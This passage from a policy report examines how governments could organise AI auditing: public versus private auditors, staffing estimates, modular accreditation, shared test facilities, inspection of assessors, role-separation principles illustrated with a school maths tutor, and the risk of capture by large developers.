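Stein and colleagues derived from this three steps for deciding who should do an audit. The first is to ask whether the audit is critical enough to need an auditor the company did not choose. The second is to ask who has the staff and access, or could efficiently acquire them. The third is to pick the type of auditor that fits both answers. For advanced AI, they concluded that public staff, or experts appointed by a public body, should carry out the most sensitive tests, such as attacks on a model that require access to its internals. Private auditors under public oversight could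 examine governance and most security arrangements, and run standard tests through an ordinary interface.

This division fits the earlier worked example of a notified-body team at a frontier developer. Stein and colleagues would leave most of the tasks the team could do immediately or after training to private auditors, and would give most of the four that needed specialists to public bodies. A government could therefore let private certifiers do governance audits for both products and frontier developers, and spend public money on the scarce specialists.

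Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public staff for auditing. They scaled the staff of comparable public bodies to the revenue of the US generative AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. They call the estimate rough. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of audits. If a $25 billion industry needed 300 staff, the same method would require 2,400 for a $200 billion one, even if the number of developers had not changed.

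Counting the work directly is a more useful check. Stein and colleagues assume that studying one threat may take up to a dozen auditors. If ten developers each needed four such studies a year, and each study took three months, the studies would occupy up to 120 auditors. A public body would also need staff to develop tests and supervise private auditors, so a total of a few hundred people is plausible.

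The comparison shows how industries divide the work, but Stein and colleagues did not measure which arrangements work best. A common arrangement can still work badly, as it did for credit ratings in 2008.

### Making the capacity reusable

Accreditation could be modular, whoever employs the assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme in which all frontier auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or alignment. A government could extend this programme to products by adding endorsements for medical imaging or education. If accreditors needed 60 days to check an organisation's basic competence and independence, and 30 days for each endorsement, three separate accreditations would take 270 days, compared with 150 for one core check and three endorsements.

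Few organisations would earn every endorsement, so many audits would need a consortium with one accountable lead. Brundage and colleagues want this lead auditor to see the results of any security assessment, even one done under a separate contract. Otherwise the consortium could miss a danger that is visible only when its members' findings are combined. For example, a security firm might report that some contractors can copy a model's weights, while a model tester reports that the safeguards are easy to remove from a copy. The lead auditor would need both reports to see that a contractor could obtain a model without safeguards.

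Assessors could also share test methods and facilities. Kalkar and colleagues want research institutes or standards bodies to check whether each method measures what it is supposed to, and to publish protocols and test materials. They cite as a precedent the US nuclear regulator's guidance on comparing computer models of reactors with experimental data. Where AI test questions have to stay secret, a shared facility with secure computers could run the tests for a health regulator and a frontier auditor without giving either a copy of the questions.

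Staff exchanges would spread knowledge that is hard to write down. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets agencies borrow academics and other technical experts. A frontier evaluator could spend six months at a health regulator, and a device assessor could spend six months learning to test AI agents. The usual conflict-of-interest rules would have to apply to anyone from a developer.

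Finally, someone has to inspect the assessors, as the PCAOB does for financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Kalkar and colleagues would have inspectors check a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that prompted credible complaints. An assessor whose conclusion lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and would get no new work after serious or repeated failures. They also want the inspecting body to do no evaluations itself, so a single public agency that did all the assessments would need an outside inspector.

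### Who does what: a school tutor

Kalkar and colleagues propose four principles for dividing these roles:

1. An assessor's findings are evidence, and others decide what to do about them.
2. Those who set the rules do not apply them.
3. Those who apply the rules do not police themselves.
4. Those who pay for evaluations do not control them.

They illustrate the principles with a hypothetical company that sells 200 schools a maths tutor for 12-year-olds, built on a frontier model. Lawmakers require an independent evaluation of such products, and a standards body has specified what evaluators must check. The company pays into the pooled fund, which assigns an IVO qualified in both AI and education.

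Before testing, the IVO records which version it will examine, which pupils could be affected and what evidence it needs. It asks the company for classroom records and the frontier developer for details of the model's safeguards. If the developer refuses, an arbitration authority decides whether it must comply. If the evidence is still missing, the IVO can report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the developer cannot pass by withholding evidence.

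Suppose the IVO finds that the tutor teaches a wrong method in 3% of lessons overall and in 10% of lessons with pupils still learning English. A school might stop using the tutor with those pupils, and a regulator might require a correction, but the IVO itself does not ban the product. If the company disputes the result, a panel of other IVOs reviews it. The company and the body that supervises IVOs receive the full report. The frontier developer receives only the findings about its model, and parents can read a public summary that includes the limits of the test.

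This division makes it fairly clear who is to blame if something goes wrong. But treating findings only as evidence fits badly with product certification, because a notified body both examines a product and decides whether to certify it. An organisation that did both kinds of work would have to explain which role it was playing. The usual separation between evaluators and the people who decide on certificates would help.

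The arrangement may also be too elaborate for a small company. If the tutor costs each school $2,000 a year, the company earns $400,000, and a $100,000 evaluation would take a quarter of that. Kalkar and colleagues propose fees on a sliding scale and would require an IVO only where the risk justifies one. They acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan do not exist yet.

### Failure, delay and the influence of large developers

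A shared technical centre is a single point of failure. If its test for dangerous medical advice is flawed, every regulator that uses the test will make the same mistake. A government can also close the centre, as happened to the Office of Evaluation Sciences. The best protection is a second laboratory that can repeat the most important tests, though this costs more. As a further safeguard, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the board members of the body that oversees auditors.

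Committees may also work too slowly. Kalkar and colleagues put the average interval between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, while standards often take years. Brundage and colleagues would keep the formal goals stable and let auditors change their methods as models change.

Detailed standards can be written faster, as they were in China. According to Hadfield and Clark, China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a standards committee had turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. But the effect on the systems' quality is still unknown, and a test written quickly can measure the wrong thing.

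The influence of the largest developers is harder to limit, because they know most about the technology and can afford to send staff to every meeting. Hadfield and Clark cite research on US accounting standards in which industry groups supplied 60–65% of consultation responses. Hadfield and Clark also paid about $2,500 for 14 ISO standards on AI, which could discourage a small charity from taking part. Mueller (2026) argues that private standards outperform regulation on expertise and adaptability, but concedes that industry can capture them, a risk Mueller thinks careful design and government support can manage.

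For AI, that would mean letting developers give technical advice without a vote on the rules or on who assesses them. Public funds could pay for small companies, teachers and patients to take part. Elected officials should decide which harms count, since developers might otherwise define them narrowly. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would allow government action only against an imminent catastrophe, such as one that could kill 50 people, so it would not cover an AI tutor that teaches children the wrong maths.

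### Steps that help under any design

Before choosing between these designs, governments can take useful steps such as banning contract terms that forbid customers to test AI products. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that almost bought an AI system under a licence prohibiting any "test or review" of it, and got the restriction removed only in last-minute negotiations. Under the original terms, no public or private assessor could have examined the system for the school.

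Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Developers could offer much of this protection immediately by promising not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts. Governments could create demand for audits by requiring them for the frontier AI they buy for health and defence. Partnership on AI recommends bringing companies, researchers and civil society together to agree which kinds of assessor suit which risks, so that new assessors know what to train for.

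Someone should also measure whether assessors agree with each other, one of the quality checks that Brundage and colleagues recommend funding. An organiser could give 20 teams the same two files, one on an AI medical product and one on a frontier developer. If the teams agreed about the product but not the developer, the government would know to improve the methods for frontier audits before licensing more auditors.
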